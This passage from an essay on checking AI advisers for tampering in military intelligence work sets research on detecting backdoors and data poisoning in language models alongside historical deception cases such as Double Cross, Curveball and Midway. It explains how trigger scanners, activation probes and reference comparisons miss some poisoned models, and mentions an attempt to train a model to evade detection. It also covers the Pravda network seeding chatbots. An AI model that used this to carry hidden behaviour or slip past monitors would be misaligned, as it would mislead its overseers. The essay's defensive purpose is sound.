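Hughes and colleagues partly solved the problem of telling planted triggers from other candidates by measuring how much each candidate weakened the link between the model's weights and its refusal to answer. Planted triggers weakened it much more than most jailbreaks did. Keeping only the candidates that reduced the link to 80% or less of its normal strength removed most of the false positives and kept nearly all the triggers. However, *ToxScreen* gives a cut-off of 70% in its method section but uses 80% in its results. The filter needs testing on new models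 with the cut-off fixed beforehand.

### Poisoning with no trigger to find

Sun and colleagues ran Microsoft's released scanner without modification on 18 models in which a type of task sets off the poisoned behaviour. It flagged none of them. Their median score was 0.14, slightly below the median of 0.17 for eight clean models. The two highest scores in the test, 0.86 and 1.00, came from models with an explicit trigger.

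The scanner detected none of the 18 models, which is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 15%, so it might catch a few such models in a larger sample. More importantly, the text it extracted from every model contained fragments of the planted content. The scanner still missed the models because it searches leaked text for something that works as a trigger, and these models had no trigger.

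Sun and colleagues also tried the scanner on four models that did have an explicit trigger, and it detected only two. A scanner with the 88% detection rate that Bullwinkel and colleagues measured would detect two or fewer out of four about 8% of the time. Four models are too few to overturn the earlier figure, but the result is a reason to repeat the measurement on backdoors that the scanner's designers did not build or choose.

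### Probes on internal activations

As a model processes an input, each layer produces a set of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier applied to these activations. To build one, the investigator collects activations from two kinds of input and finds the direction in which the two groups differ most. The probe scores each new input by how far its activations lie in that direction.

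Researchers usually measure a probe by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1.0, and random guessing gives 0.5. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting models, describes probes with AUCs above 0.99 on a backdoored test model, even though the examples used to build them contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Reese and colleagues also found that probes can detect Trojans in language models, often most easily in the early to middle layers, but that the probes' performance depended significantly on how the target behaviour was inserted during training.

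An investigator who runs a probe on a thousand ordinary questions before deployment will probably find nothing, because the backdoor is inactive until its trigger appears. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring an adviser in use, where they could flag a false answer as it is given. But most answers in use are honest, so a probe that wrongly flags only 0.2% of them would still raise about 200 false alarms a day on an adviser that answers 100,000 questions daily.

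The signal a probe detects accompanies the trigger but may not cause the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) broke the activations of backdoored models into separate features and found some that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Switching off the features in two types of component rarely stopped the backdoor, but switching off others, in the main stream of information that passes from layer to layer, could stop it. An engineer who disables whatever the probe detects may therefore leave the backdoor working.

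Anomaly detection that works well on triggered inputs does not work on every kind of poisoning. Sun and colleagues tested whether answers containing planted content looked unusual inside their models. The AUC across 9,720 answers was 0.519, hardly better than chance.

### Comparison with a clean reference

Many AI advisers start as a public model that a supplier fine-tunes for a particular use. If the public version is still available, an investigator can compare it with the fine-tuned one. Sun and colleagues based their own detector on this comparison, using only the models' outputs.

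One detection method gives a fine-tuned model and its original the same prompts from 141 types of task and measures how much their next-word predictions differ. It then samples full answers on the three types with the largest differences and looks for wording that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the original's. The method reported the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned models, including 45 of the 53 in which the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

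Another of their tests measured the value of the baseline by giving the detector the right task but removing the comparison with the original model. The detector caught 107 of the 108 poisoned models but raised false alarms in 96 of 430 tests on clean ones. With the comparison, it caught 64 and raised no false alarms. Repeated wording is common in honest answers, much as missing security checks were common among free SOE operators, so it is evidence only when the investigator knows how often a clean model would repeat the same words.

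An anomaly can also be harder to detect when it resembles the original model's normal behavior. The detector missed two of three models that reliably inserted the word "Birds" into verse, because the original model often wrote about birds too.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a way to build a closer reference. The investigator needs the suspect model, a public model assumed to be clean, and about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns to reproduce the suspect's activations on those prompts. Since they almost certainly don't contain the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The investigator then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and measures the remaining gap for each prompt x:

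s(x) = Σ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

Here h stands for the activations in one layer, and the sum covers all layers. A large gap means the suspect model is doing something the copy had no chance to learn.

The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by this gap for each of eight backdoored models, and the groups related to the trigger always ranked well above chance. The gap was also large for neighbouring subjects. For the backdoor that responds to an obsession with Harry Potter, even ordinary questions about the books scored about 3.3 standard deviations above the average group. An investigator could notice this without guessing the trigger, whereas a search of the same model's leaked text had produced only weak evidence. When the researchers tried to train a model to evade the method, the backdoor activated on fewer than half of the inputs that should have triggered it, though they tried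 this on only one backdoor.

The method ranks groups by score, so some group will come first even in a clean model. If the scores of clean groups follow a bell curve, about 26 of 518 will exceed the researchers' 5% threshold by chance, and someone has to read them and decide whether they are meaningful. Neighbouring subjects also don't help if the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters. The tests covered only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers deliberately placed a few groups close to the triggers.

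Hughes and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a trusted reference is available. That seems too strong for an adviser built on a well-known public model, but the reference may also have been tampered with. If someone poisoned the public model before the supplier fine-tuned it, both versions could share the backdoor, and comparing them would not reveal it. Marks avoided the same problem with the Dutch radio traffic by comparing it with messages from other countries. The nearest equivalent for an AI adviser is a reference from a different developer, trained on different data. That reference would differ from the suspect model in many innocent ways, and if both developers used the public web, they may have trained on the same poisoned data.

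### Natural Trojans

A model can develop a fault that works like a backdoor even if nobody has tampered with it. If nearly all the cows in its training pictures stand on grass, it may learn to recognise cows partly by the grass. Reese and colleagues call such faults natural Trojans. They caused persistent false alarms in TrojAI because a detector that searches for inputs with a disproportionate effect on the model's output also finds these shortcuts.

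A natural Trojan is a real anomaly that can be wrongly attributed to an enemy, like a security check that an honest operator forgot. TrojAI's testers studied these faults by adding small patches to images and measuring how reliably the patches changed the model's answer. They also found that false alarms sometimes correlated with how much adversarial training a clean model had received. This training uses deliberately misleading inputs to make a model more robust. A developer's safety measures can therefore affect how suspicious a model looks.

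Ordinary fine-tuning produces similar false alarms in language models. Sun and colleagues' detector flagged two clean models for using words that the original models had not used. After fine-tuning, one often wrote "make sure" when it summarised dialogues, and the other used "record" in nearly every answer on the task it had trained on.

An accidental fault can still do harm. Suppose an image classifier learns to recognise missile launchers by the concrete pads on which they usually stand. An enemy who discovers this can hide a launcher from the classifier by parking it on a dirt track, without touching the model. The owner should correct the fault whatever its cause, but the cause matters when deciding whether to distrust everything else from the same supplier.

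The methods in this section provide little evidence about whether anyone installed a behaviour on purpose. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports a modest signal on politically sensitive Chinese topics in two Chinese models, but the researchers caution that it cannot show intent. A difference in activations could come from a deliberate instruction, the selection of training data, or the way the developer taught the model to refuse requests.

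### Why removal does not settle the matter

An investigator who finds a Trojan can try to remove it and keep the model, but Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is an unsolved problem and that defenders cannot be certain a treated model is clean. In TrojAI's later years, teams tried blocking or cleaning suspicious inputs and retraining or pruning the model. Some methods sharply reduced the Trojan's effect while preserving most of the model's accuracy.

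To certify that a backdoor has been removed, an evaluator would have to show that no input still triggers the behaviour. A model that no longer responds to the known trigger might still respond to a variant. In experiments by Hughes and colleagues, pruning, which deletes parts of a network, had unpredictable effects. Deleting half of the attention heads roughly halved the success of backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests. But some forms of pruning increased negative answers in models with backdoors that turn the tone negative. After 90% of the targeted parts were deleted, these models scored no better than chance on a test of general knowledge, and 61 to 81% of their answers were negative, compared with 46% before. The automatic judge may have misclassified some broken text as hostile, but pruning clearly did not produce a clean and useful model.

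Replacing a tampered model with one from an independent source is safer than repairing it, but may be very expensive if the AI adviser took years to build and adapt.

### Deciding what to expect

Heuer advised dealing with missing evidence by starting with a hypothesis and working out what signs it would produce. Each detector in this section contains such a hypothesis, usually in its code. Microsoft's scanner works best if the poisoned model leaks a short trigger that produces a predictable change. Sun and colleagues' detector depends on the planted content repeating the same words and on the affected task being on its list of 141 tasks. When they removed the affected task from the list, the detector passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

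A clean result should therefore be treated as evidence only against the kinds of tampering that the detector could have found. The manipulation most useful to a military deceiver is a slight bias on one subject, expressed in fluent text, which has no fixed wording and need not have a trigger word. The *ToxScreen* model closest to this disparaged a named person whenever that person came up. Hughes and colleagues report that this behavior could not be found by a search through tokens, or by a defender who did not already suspect who the target was.

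An intelligence service can often make a good guess at the target, because it knows which of its decisions an enemy would most like to influence. It could use questions about those subjects as prompts for activation matching, along with similar questions about countries and weapons that don't interest the enemy. If the activation gap is large for one country's missile forces and small for other countries', ordinary fine-tuning is a less likely explanation, unless the supplier trained the adviser specifically on that country.

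The supplier can test whether the suspect examples caused an anomaly by training a second model in the same way without them. When Sun and colleagues did this for three tasks, one of their internal signals ranked the affected task first in both the clean and the poisoned model, so it had detected the subject of the training rather than the poison. A customer without the training data cannot run this control and would have to rely on the supplier, who may be the suspect.

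## Independent channels and false corroboration

An organisation that doubts its supplier's account of an AI adviser can check it against other channels. Intelligence services compare the reports of an agent they doubt with those of other agents, photographs and intercepted messages. Agreement is strong evidence if the other channels would probably have disagreed had the claim been false. It is much weaker if one deceiver controls them all, or if they all got the claim from the same source.

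Deceivers try to control as many channels as they can, because one channel outside their control can expose the deception, as U-2 photographs of Cuba did. But Heuer thinks such channels expose deceptions less often than one might expect, because targets can explain away even a leak that ought to reveal the whole plan.

### Germany's agents in Britain

The best-documented case of a deceiver controlling a whole group of sources is the Double Cross system, through which Britain ran Germany's spies during the Second World War. In *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, Masterman (1972) claims that MI5, the British security service, "actively ran and controlled" German espionage in the country. He wrote the account in 1945 as an internal report, with access to the files.

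German procedure helped the system grow because the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, often told new spies to contact an agent already in Britain, and that agent was usually working for MI5. *Operation Fortitude* (Tavares, 2001) reports that Germany sent 21 agents ahead of its planned invasion. Twenty surrendered or were captured, and the other killed himself.

From January 1941, the Twenty Committee (named for the Roman numeral XX, a double cross) met every week to decide what the agents could tell the Germans. It made sure that the agents did not contradict one another on important facts or on anything the Germans could easily check. It also kept their reports from being too similar, because reports from a dozen spies who all noticed the same things would have looked like the work of one author.

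In 1944, the Allies used the agents to support Fortitude, a plan to make Germany expect the main invasion near Calais and treat the Normandy landings as a diversion. The threat to Calais was a largely imaginary army group in south-east England. In late April, a Spanish double agent code-named Garbo reported that two American divisions had moved to the Dover area. A few days later, a Polish double agent code-named Brutus reported the same move. The Abwehr took this as independent confirmation, but one division was still in Wales and the other in Wiltshire.

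Garbo's own network supplied more apparent confirmation. By the spring of 1944 it had 14 agents and 11 contacts, all of them imaginary except Garbo. The British also gave their agents different kinds of evidence. Tate, supposedly a farm worker, said he had befriended a railway clerk and obtained the arrangements for moving the troops to the ports. Mullet claimed to work for an insurance company that the government had asked for its records on the Calais area. Masterman admits that nobody knows whether the insurance story had any effect.

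On the night of 8 June, two days after the landings, Garbo reported that Normandy was a diversion and that the next attack would probably come near Calais. Hitler soon stopped an armoured division that was about to move to Normandy, and about seven divisions stayed near Calais for a fortnight. It is hard to tell how much Garbo's report influenced these decisions, because German commanders already expected a landing near Calais and had missile sites to protect there.

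### What Germany could not check

Masterman lists six sources from which Germany could learn about Britain: agents, air reconnaissance, radio intercepts, prisoners of war, neutral embassies, and pre-war knowledge updated from the newspapers. Britain controlled only the agents completely, yet the other sources did not expose the deception.

Air reconnaissance had the best chance of doing so, since it could show empty fields where the imaginary army was supposed to be. But Allied fighters kept most German aircraft away. The German command in the west complained that since the autumn of 1942 it had been unable to reconnoitre England's southern harbours quickly and regularly, and that occasional flights were of little value. The Allies prepared for such flights anyway. English Heritage's *D-Day Deception* describes dummy landing craft made of scaffolding tubes, canvas and empty barrels. According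 to *Postscript*, an online account of German air operations, nothing in a German assessment from D-Day suggests that German aircraft had photographed the dummies.

German radio operators could listen freely, but the Allies had also prepared what they would hear. Signallers in the tunnels under Dover Castle transmitted coded messages around the clock for the imaginary army group. A German analyst who compared these intercepts with Brutus's reports would have found that they agreed, because the Allies had written both. Some deceptive transmissions went unheard. Tavares cites evidence that German listening units in Norway, the target of a parallel deception, had moved to Finland to monitor the Soviet Union.

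Prisoners were a channel the Allies did not control, and they made the deception stronger. Soldiers captured in Normandy belonged to real units that the double agents had reported accurately, so the Germans concluded that the agents were reliable and became readier to believe in the divisions supposedly still in Kent. An independent check is useful only if it tests the part of the story that might be false, and a prisoner could confirm that his own division existed but knew nothing about the imaginary ones.

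Germany also had a few human sources whom the British did not control, but independence from the deceiver is of little use if a source has no access to the facts. One, code-named Ostro, sent reports from Lisbon that he attributed to agents in England, but he had invented the agents and relied on rumour and guesswork. The Twenty Committee worried that he might name Normandy by accident, and it considered several schemes to eliminate him, none of which worked. In Stockholm, a German officer named Karl Heinz Kraemer reached the same conclusion as Garbo at about the same time, which Tavares attributes to luck. Neither man could see what was happening in England.

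The British did not know at first how complete their control was. The Germans had told Hittite, one of the British double agents, to order late breakfasts at a London hotel until somebody approached him, which suggested that Germany had a spy in the city whom MI5 had missed. No such spy existed, but the possibility gave Germany some protection, because for years the committee vetted every message in case a spy could contradict it. Masterman thinks this caution wasted opportunities.

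Controlling many channels also has risks for the deceiver. If the Germans had realised that one agent was lying, they could have assumed the opposite of what he reported and worked out where the invasion would come. Some planners wanted to use only Garbo's network for this reason. They eventually agreed with MI5 that the most trusted agents would pass the important falsehoods and the others would send minor material.

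Historians still disagree about how much the agents achieved. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* questions whether the Abwehr's faith in the agents shows that the German High Command shared it. Abwehr officers had a motive to defend their agents because their own careers depended on them. However, the Allies captured a German map from May 1944 that showed many of the imaginary formations, and the British had learned from decoded German messages that Berlin was receiving the agents' reports.

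### Curveball

Sources can also appear to confirm one another when nobody is coordinating them. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi chemical engineer who had defected to Germany said Iraq had mobile plants for making biological weapons. American agencies called him Curveball. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, the CIA never had access to him because German intelligence controlled him and passed on what he said.

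Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the claim to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003. The Senate intelligence committee and a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb later examined it. As the National Security Archive notes, both found that the claim rested mainly on Curveball. The commission concluded that he was a fabricator.

Another defector had seemed to support his account. The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, had put this second man in touch with American defence intelligence. In early 2002 he said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories to evade inspectors. The CIA and a foreign intelligence service soon judged that he was making things up, and defence intelligence issued a warning about him. But it did not withdraw his report, and analysts used it again in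 the national intelligence estimate of October 2002.

The commission reported no evidence that the exile group, or anyone else, had told Curveball what to say. Two people who want to please the same audience may independently invent similar stories, especially when the audience's fears are public knowledge.

Other support came from an engineering test. Leitenberg's *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity* cites an internal CIA message of 20 December 2002. The message said American contractors had reproduced the design Curveball described, listed this as confirmation, and added "it works". The test showed that somebody could build such a plant, but not that Iraq had done so. A chemical engineer inventing a weapons plant would probably describe one that worked. If 90% of true accounts and 70% of an engineer's inventions would pass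 the test, passing it raises the odds that the account is true by a factor of only about 1.3.

Confidence also spread from one subject to another. An analyst told the commission that Curveball's claims about biological weapons had encouraged chemical weapons specialists to make bolder judgements. Someone reading that Iraq had both biological and chemical weapons might have thought that each finding made the other more plausible, without knowing that the biological finding had helped produce the chemical one.

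One channel, satellite imagery, did contradict him by showing a wall at a site he had described, where he said the trailers drove in and out. According to the commission, analysts suggested that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary structure to deceive American intelligence. Heuer had warned about this kind of explanation, and it made the independent evidence useless.

Some officials also say they never heard about the doubts. John McLaughlin, then the CIA's deputy director, said in a statement published by the Federation of American Scientists that he did not know before Powell's speech that a likely fabricator had supplied some of the material, but testimony to the commission suggested otherwise.

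### How much agreement is worth

A formula shows how quickly a small chance of common control reduces the value of agreement. Suppose n channels all confirm a claim. Let f be the chance that an honest channel confirms a false claim by mistake, and d the chance that one deceiver controls every channel. If the claim is false, the chance that all of them confirm it is:

P(all confirm | false) = d + (1 − d)fⁿ

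The first term covers a deceiver who makes every channel agree. The second covers honest channels that all happen to make the same mistake.

Suppose an analyst gives a claim a 10% chance of being true before hearing from three channels. Each honest channel confirms 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If the claim is true, all three will confirm it with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%. If it is false and nobody controls the channels, all three will confirm it with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. After three confirmations, the analyst should raise the claim's probability to about 88%.

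Now suppose there is a 5% chance that one deceiver controls all three. The chance that they confirm a false claim rises from 0.8% to 5.8%, and the analyst's belief should reach only about 50%. Adding more channels of the same kind does not help:

| Channels that all confirm | Belief if d = 0 | Belief if d = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 27% |
| 2 | 64% | 45% |
| 3 | 88% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 42% |
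| 10 | more than 99.9% | 19% |

Belief falls after the third channel because honest channels make mistakes. Ten honest channels would all confirm a true claim only about 11% of the time, so unanimous agreement starts to look like deception. The Twenty Committee avoided this problem by letting its agents differ. A careful deceiver would do the same, so some disagreement does not prove that the channels are honest.

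The calculation is simplified. For example, it ignores the possibility that a deceiver might also use the channels to deny a true claim, which would lower the 50% to about 48%. The value of d is also a guess, but a guess of 5% is usually easier to defend than an assumption of zero.

One channel that the deceiver certainly does not control provides stronger evidence than several that he might control. Adding such a channel to the original three raises belief in the claim from 50% to 80% if it confirms the claim, and lowers belief to 20% if it contradicts them. Adding a fourth channel that the same deceiver might control would instead lower belief slightly, to 47%.

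Analysts who count reports without asking where they came from will become too confident. This fits Heuer's doubts about collecting more information as a remedy for deception. The psychologist Paul Slovic gave eight horse-racing handicappers 5, 10, 20 and then 40 facts about each horse. Their predictions did not improve on average, but the handicappers grew steadily more confident. Heuer accepts that new information can help when it clearly separates one explanation from another. However, he notes that American technical systems had improved answers to narrow factual questions much more than estimates of what an opponent intended.

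### Models that make the same mistakes

An analyst who distrusts an AI adviser might put the same question to models from two other companies. If all three agree, they may still not be three independent sources, because most large models learn from much the same public web and developers sometimes train models on the output of other models. The three may therefore share errors.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how similar the errors of more than 350 models were. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

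Shared errors make a second opinion less valuable, as an invented example shows. Suppose two models each get 20% of four-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent and spread evenly across the three wrong options, about 2% of the answers they agree on will be wrong. Now suppose that when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that they then choose the same wrong answer in 60% of cases. About 8% of the answers they agree on will be wrong. That is still better than the 20% error rate of either model alone, but it is about four times the rate an analyst might expect from assuming the errors were independent.

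Using one model to judge another has a related weakness. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for differences in ability. It also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

Models also give similar answers to questions without a right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers formed two main groups, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. An intelligence assessment is closer to this task than to a multiple-choice test, because the analyst has to choose what to mention. If several models leave out the same possibility, comparing their answers will not reveal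 the omission.

These experiments measured ordinary errors in models from 2025 or earlier, and none tested deliberate poisoning. Poisoned web pages could also reach several companies' models, but each company filters its data and does further training differently, so a planted behaviour might survive in one model and disappear from another. Disagreement between models is therefore still worth investigating, even though their agreement is weak evidence. If three models give similar assessments of every country in a region except one, an analyst should find out why they disagree about that one.

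### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites with separate names and addresses, many of them aimed at particular countries or languages. (It is unrelated to the Soviet newspaper.) The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram accounts, often in machine translation. The network had about 150 sites in early 2025, and by one estimate it published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read them, so some researchers suspect the articles are meant for search engines and AI systems.

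A story on 20 of these sites has only one origin, but a chatbot that searches the web might treat them as 20 sources or tell its user that several outlets have reported the story. The network's material can also reach models through more respectable sites. Hershkovitz describes how it has entered some language editions of Wikipedia, which developers use to train models and chatbots consult when they answer.

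The strongest evidence of an effect on chatbots comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In an audit published in March 2025, it tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in about 33% of 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to articles on the network's sites. The Common Crawl search that Breaking Defense described suggests that the network's content also reaches chatbots through training data.

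Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They tested four chatbots and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, often with a warning that the claim was disputed. The references appeared mostly in answers to narrow questions on which better sources had published little. They argue that the chatbots were filling a gap in the available information, and that the results do not show a successful effort to manipulate the models.

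The two studies asked different questions, which probably explains much of the difference in their results. NewsGuard chose stories that it knew the network had promoted, and some of its prompts assumed the falsehood was true or asked the chatbot to write an article based on it, so its 33% figure is a poor estimate of what ordinary users see. Neither study could easily separate what a chatbot had learned in training from what it had just found on the web. Companies have since replaced most of the models tested.

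The gaps matter more for intelligence work than for ordinary use. Analysts often ask about obscure places, minor officials and events that are a few hours old, and the network's pages may be most of what a search on these subjects returns. An AI adviser that consults the open web should therefore trace each report to its origin and count origins instead of websites. Matching mistakes, translated phrases and publication times can help show that several pages came from one text.

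### What independence would require

To provide a real check, a second AI adviser would need different sources as well as a different developer. If both advisers read the same document store, they will both summarise any forged report in it. Two products with different brand names may also run on the same underlying model, which a buyer can discover only by asking. Even two models with separate training data can produce the same false answer if both use images from one satellite feed that an enemy has fooled.

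A separate sensor is often a better check than a second model. If an adviser reports that an armoured brigade has left its base, a radar image of the base can contradict the report without passing through any language model. But the sensor has to observe the disputed fact, as the prisoners in Normandy show. For example, a picture of one real tank does not confirm the adviser's account of where the other 90 are going.

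People can also be an independent channel if they reach their own conclusions before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested a version of this in *To Trust or to Think*. Some participants had to either decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation, though they still followed some. They also liked these designs less, so an organisation's staff might work around them.

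An early human judgement is also less independent than it looks if the analyst learned about the subject from the same material as the machine. Hershkovitz warns that people and AI systems both rely on Wikipedia, scientific papers and public datasets, so corrupted material can mislead both in the same direction. Analysts who will check the machine's advice should therefore start from raw reports or images.

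Independent channels take money and time. A second supplier needs its own contract, security approval and maintenance, and the best alternative model may be noticeably worse than the first. Channels also disagree even when nobody has manipulated them. If two advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and make independent errors, they will contradict each other on 32% of questions, and somebody has to resolve each contradiction. Organisations may be tempted to save this effort by choosing advisers that usually agree, which would defeat the purpose of having independent channels.

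Independent review of the most serious decisions may take less labor than it first appears. US forces reportedly struck about 340 targets a day with Maven's help during the campaign against Iran. If an analyst spent half an hour examining the original evidence for each target before seeing the system's recommendation, the reviews would take 170 hours a day, which 22 people could cover in eight-hour shifts. By comparison, Maven has more than 100,000 users. Suitable analysts are scarce, and half an hour may be too little for a difficult case, but even five times as many people would be a small commitment for decisions about whom to kill.

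Routine work would need sampling instead. If analysts independently repeat a random 5% of an adviser's tasks, and always recognise a manipulated answer when they do, they have a 64% chance of catching at least one of 20 manipulated answers, but only a 5% chance of catching a backdoor that an adversary uses once. Analysts should therefore concentrate their checks on the subjects an adversary would most want to influence, with some random checks elsewhere.

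An organisation can also keep secret which tasks it checks and which other channels it uses. The British restrained their double agents for years because they could not rule out a German spy who might contradict the agents' reports. An adversary who has manipulated an AI adviser would face similar uncertainty, and might use the manipulation less often or save it for a single occasion.

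## Testing a source with questions whose answers are known

A second channel can contradict a source only if it happens to observe the same fact. An analyst can also test the source directly by choosing or creating a fact, working out what an honest source would report about it, and comparing that with the actual report. Leo Marks did this when he had a signaller send HH to a captured radio operator. The best-known test of this kind, in the Pacific in May 1942, used the enemy's own radio traffic as the source.

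### The water shortage at Midway

In the spring of 1942, US Navy codebreakers could read parts of the Japanese naval code JN-25. They gave Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, detailed intelligence about a large operation planned for June, according to NSA's *Water Shortage* (2021). The messages named its objective only as "AF". According to *BATTLE MIDWAY*, an NSA brochure, Joseph Rochefort, who ran the codebreaking unit in Hawaii, and Nimitz's intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, thought AF might be Midway, an American atoll north-west of Hawaii. Japanese code groups that began with A stood for American places, and codebreakers in the Philippines, Hawaii and Melbourne had all matched AF to Midway by April.

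Parker writes in *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway* that for about a week in mid-May, the navy's codebreaking office in Washington, and perhaps the war planners there too, thought AF was Samoa, the US West Coast or Hawaii rather than Midway. Pruitt, writing for History.com, adds Port Moresby, New Caledonia and Fiji to the list of suspected targets. Nimitz had only three aircraft carriers to send, so he could not cover all of these places.

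Parker's account of the test comes from Donald Showers, then a young officer whose desk was beside the men discussing it. Another officer, Jasper Holmes, had learned about Midway's water supply while working at the University of Hawaii, and knew that an undersea cable still connected the island to Oahu. He proposed using the cable to tell Midway's commander to send an unencrypted radio report that the island's desalination equipment had broken down. The Japanese could intercept the radio report but not the cable message. Holmes's colleague Joseph Finnegan predicted that listeners on Japanese-held Wake Island would pick up the report and pass it to Tokyo.

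On 22 May, the codebreakers in Melbourne circulated a Japanese report that the air unit at AF had radioed Hawaii that it had only enough water for two weeks. They added that they had asked Hawaii whether the American message was authentic, because if so it would confirm that AF was Midway. Apparently nobody had told them the message was a test. This made the result more convincing, because codebreakers who know what a partly decrypted message ought to say may read it that way.

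Some invented numbers show how strong the result was. Suppose an analyst thought beforehand that there was a 60% chance that AF was Midway. If it was, there was perhaps a 50% chance that the Japanese would hear the message and report it and that the Americans would read the report. If AF was somewhere else, the chance of a report that same week that AF was short of water might be one in 200. The report would raise the probability of Midway to over 99%. No report would have lowered it only to about 43%, because the Japanese on Wake might have missed the broadcast.

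The story is less well documented than its fame suggests. Parker searched Nimitz's message files and war diary without finding the order to Midway, and wrote in an earlier official history that no direct evidence of it existed. Showers then sent his letter. In his memoir, Holmes places the conversation at a different desk and credits Finnegan with ideas that Showers did not recall. But the most important piece of evidence, the Melbourne report, survives. Parker writes that it ultimately ended the controversy, although no surviving record shows how the doubters in Washington responded.

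The test showed that AF meant Midway, but not whether the Japanese really intended to attack there, since a fake plan to attack AF would have produced the same report about water. Stech and Elsässer later reanalysed the Midway evidence, treating Japanese deception as one possibility.

### Agents who could afford the truth

The Japanese passed on the water report unaltered because they did not know the Americans would read it. The people running a double agent, however, know the enemy will read every answer, and they can treat any question as a possible trap.

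German handlers sent their agents in Britain long questionnaires about factories, airfields, troops and food supplies. The British answered many of these questions truthfully, after officials in the relevant ministries had decided what was safe to reveal. Intelligence officers called such material chicken feed. A handler who checked an agent by including questions he could already answer would usually have found that the agent was right.

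Even important true information could do the Allies little harm if it reached the Germans too late. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, Garbo wrote to the Germans about the preparations, and the British made sure that his letters arrived too late to be useful. In the early hours of D-Day he tried to radio a warning of the invasion, but the German station in Madrid was not listening until the morning. Both warnings were accurate and improved his reputation.

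A perfect score can be evidence against an agent. Suppose a loyal spy, working alone and often guessing, gets 90% of checkable questions right, while a controlled agent gets 98% right because a government helps him with the facts. The chance of 20 correct answers in a row is about 12% for the loyal spy and 67% for the controlled agent, so a handler who sees such a run should become more suspicious.

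A test question is therefore useful only if the deceiver would lose something by answering truthfully and does not realise that the questioner can check the answer. The Germans had such a question in the summer of 1944, when they asked their agents where and when V-1 flying bombs were landing in London. A truthful answer would have helped them correct their aim. Jones suggested reporting real places where bombs had flown too far, but with the times of bombs that had fallen short. Aerial photographs would then confirm the damage, while the false times would make the bombs that fell short appear to have flown too far.

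The Germans could have caught this deception, because some of the bombs carried radio transmitters that showed them falling short. By most accounts, Max Wachtel, who commanded the launching regiment, compared the transmitter data with the agents' reports, but he trusted the agents and wrongly concluded that the transmitters were faulty.

### Hidden questions for an AI adviser

The same method is easy to apply to an AI adviser. Staff collect past cases in which the truth later came out, such as one about a ship's cargo that inspectors eventually opened, and add them to the ordinary work queue in the usual format. Someone then compares the adviser's answers with the verified ones. The analysts who handle the queue should not know which cases are tests either, because they may give those cases extra care.

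A model may have read the outcome of an old case during training and may be recalling it instead of assessing the evidence. Unpublished cases, and cases from after its training data ended, avoid this problem. Staff can also create a fact to test with, as the codebreakers did at Midway. If they drive 12 of their own lorries past a sensor at night and the adviser reports seven, something between the road and the report is wrong, though it could be the sensor, the software or the model.

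An adviser's overall error rate provides a baseline. If it gets 8% of all test questions wrong, it should make about four errors on 50 questions about one country. Twelve or more would happen by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such sets. That many errors would be a reason to investigate the adviser's answers about that country, but wouldn't establish tampering, because the adviser may have had poor data. Errors that all favour the same government would be more suspicious than errors in both directions.

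A poisoned model, like a controlled agent, can give true answers to test questions without hurting the attacker's plan. Hughes and colleagues gave their backdoored models four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the models' average scores stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of those of clean models with the same training. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, moved more, by up to 10 points. They fell in models with a backdoor that stopped them from refusing harmful requests and rose in models that had learned to be negative about something. Hughes and colleagues suggest monitoring TruthfulQA scores for signs of tampering. But a buyer can't measure a shift without a clean model trained the same way for comparison, and a poisoned model that scores higher on truthfulness than a clean one is likely to reassure people.

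### Changing only who benefits

Many questions that matter to a commander, such as whether a government should trust a particular supplier, have no verified answer. A paired test doesn't need one. The tester asks the adviser the same question twice and changes only who would gain from the answer. For example, the adviser might compare two bids to run a port, then compare them again with the company names swapped. If the recommendation follows the name rather than the terms of the bid, the name is influencing it.

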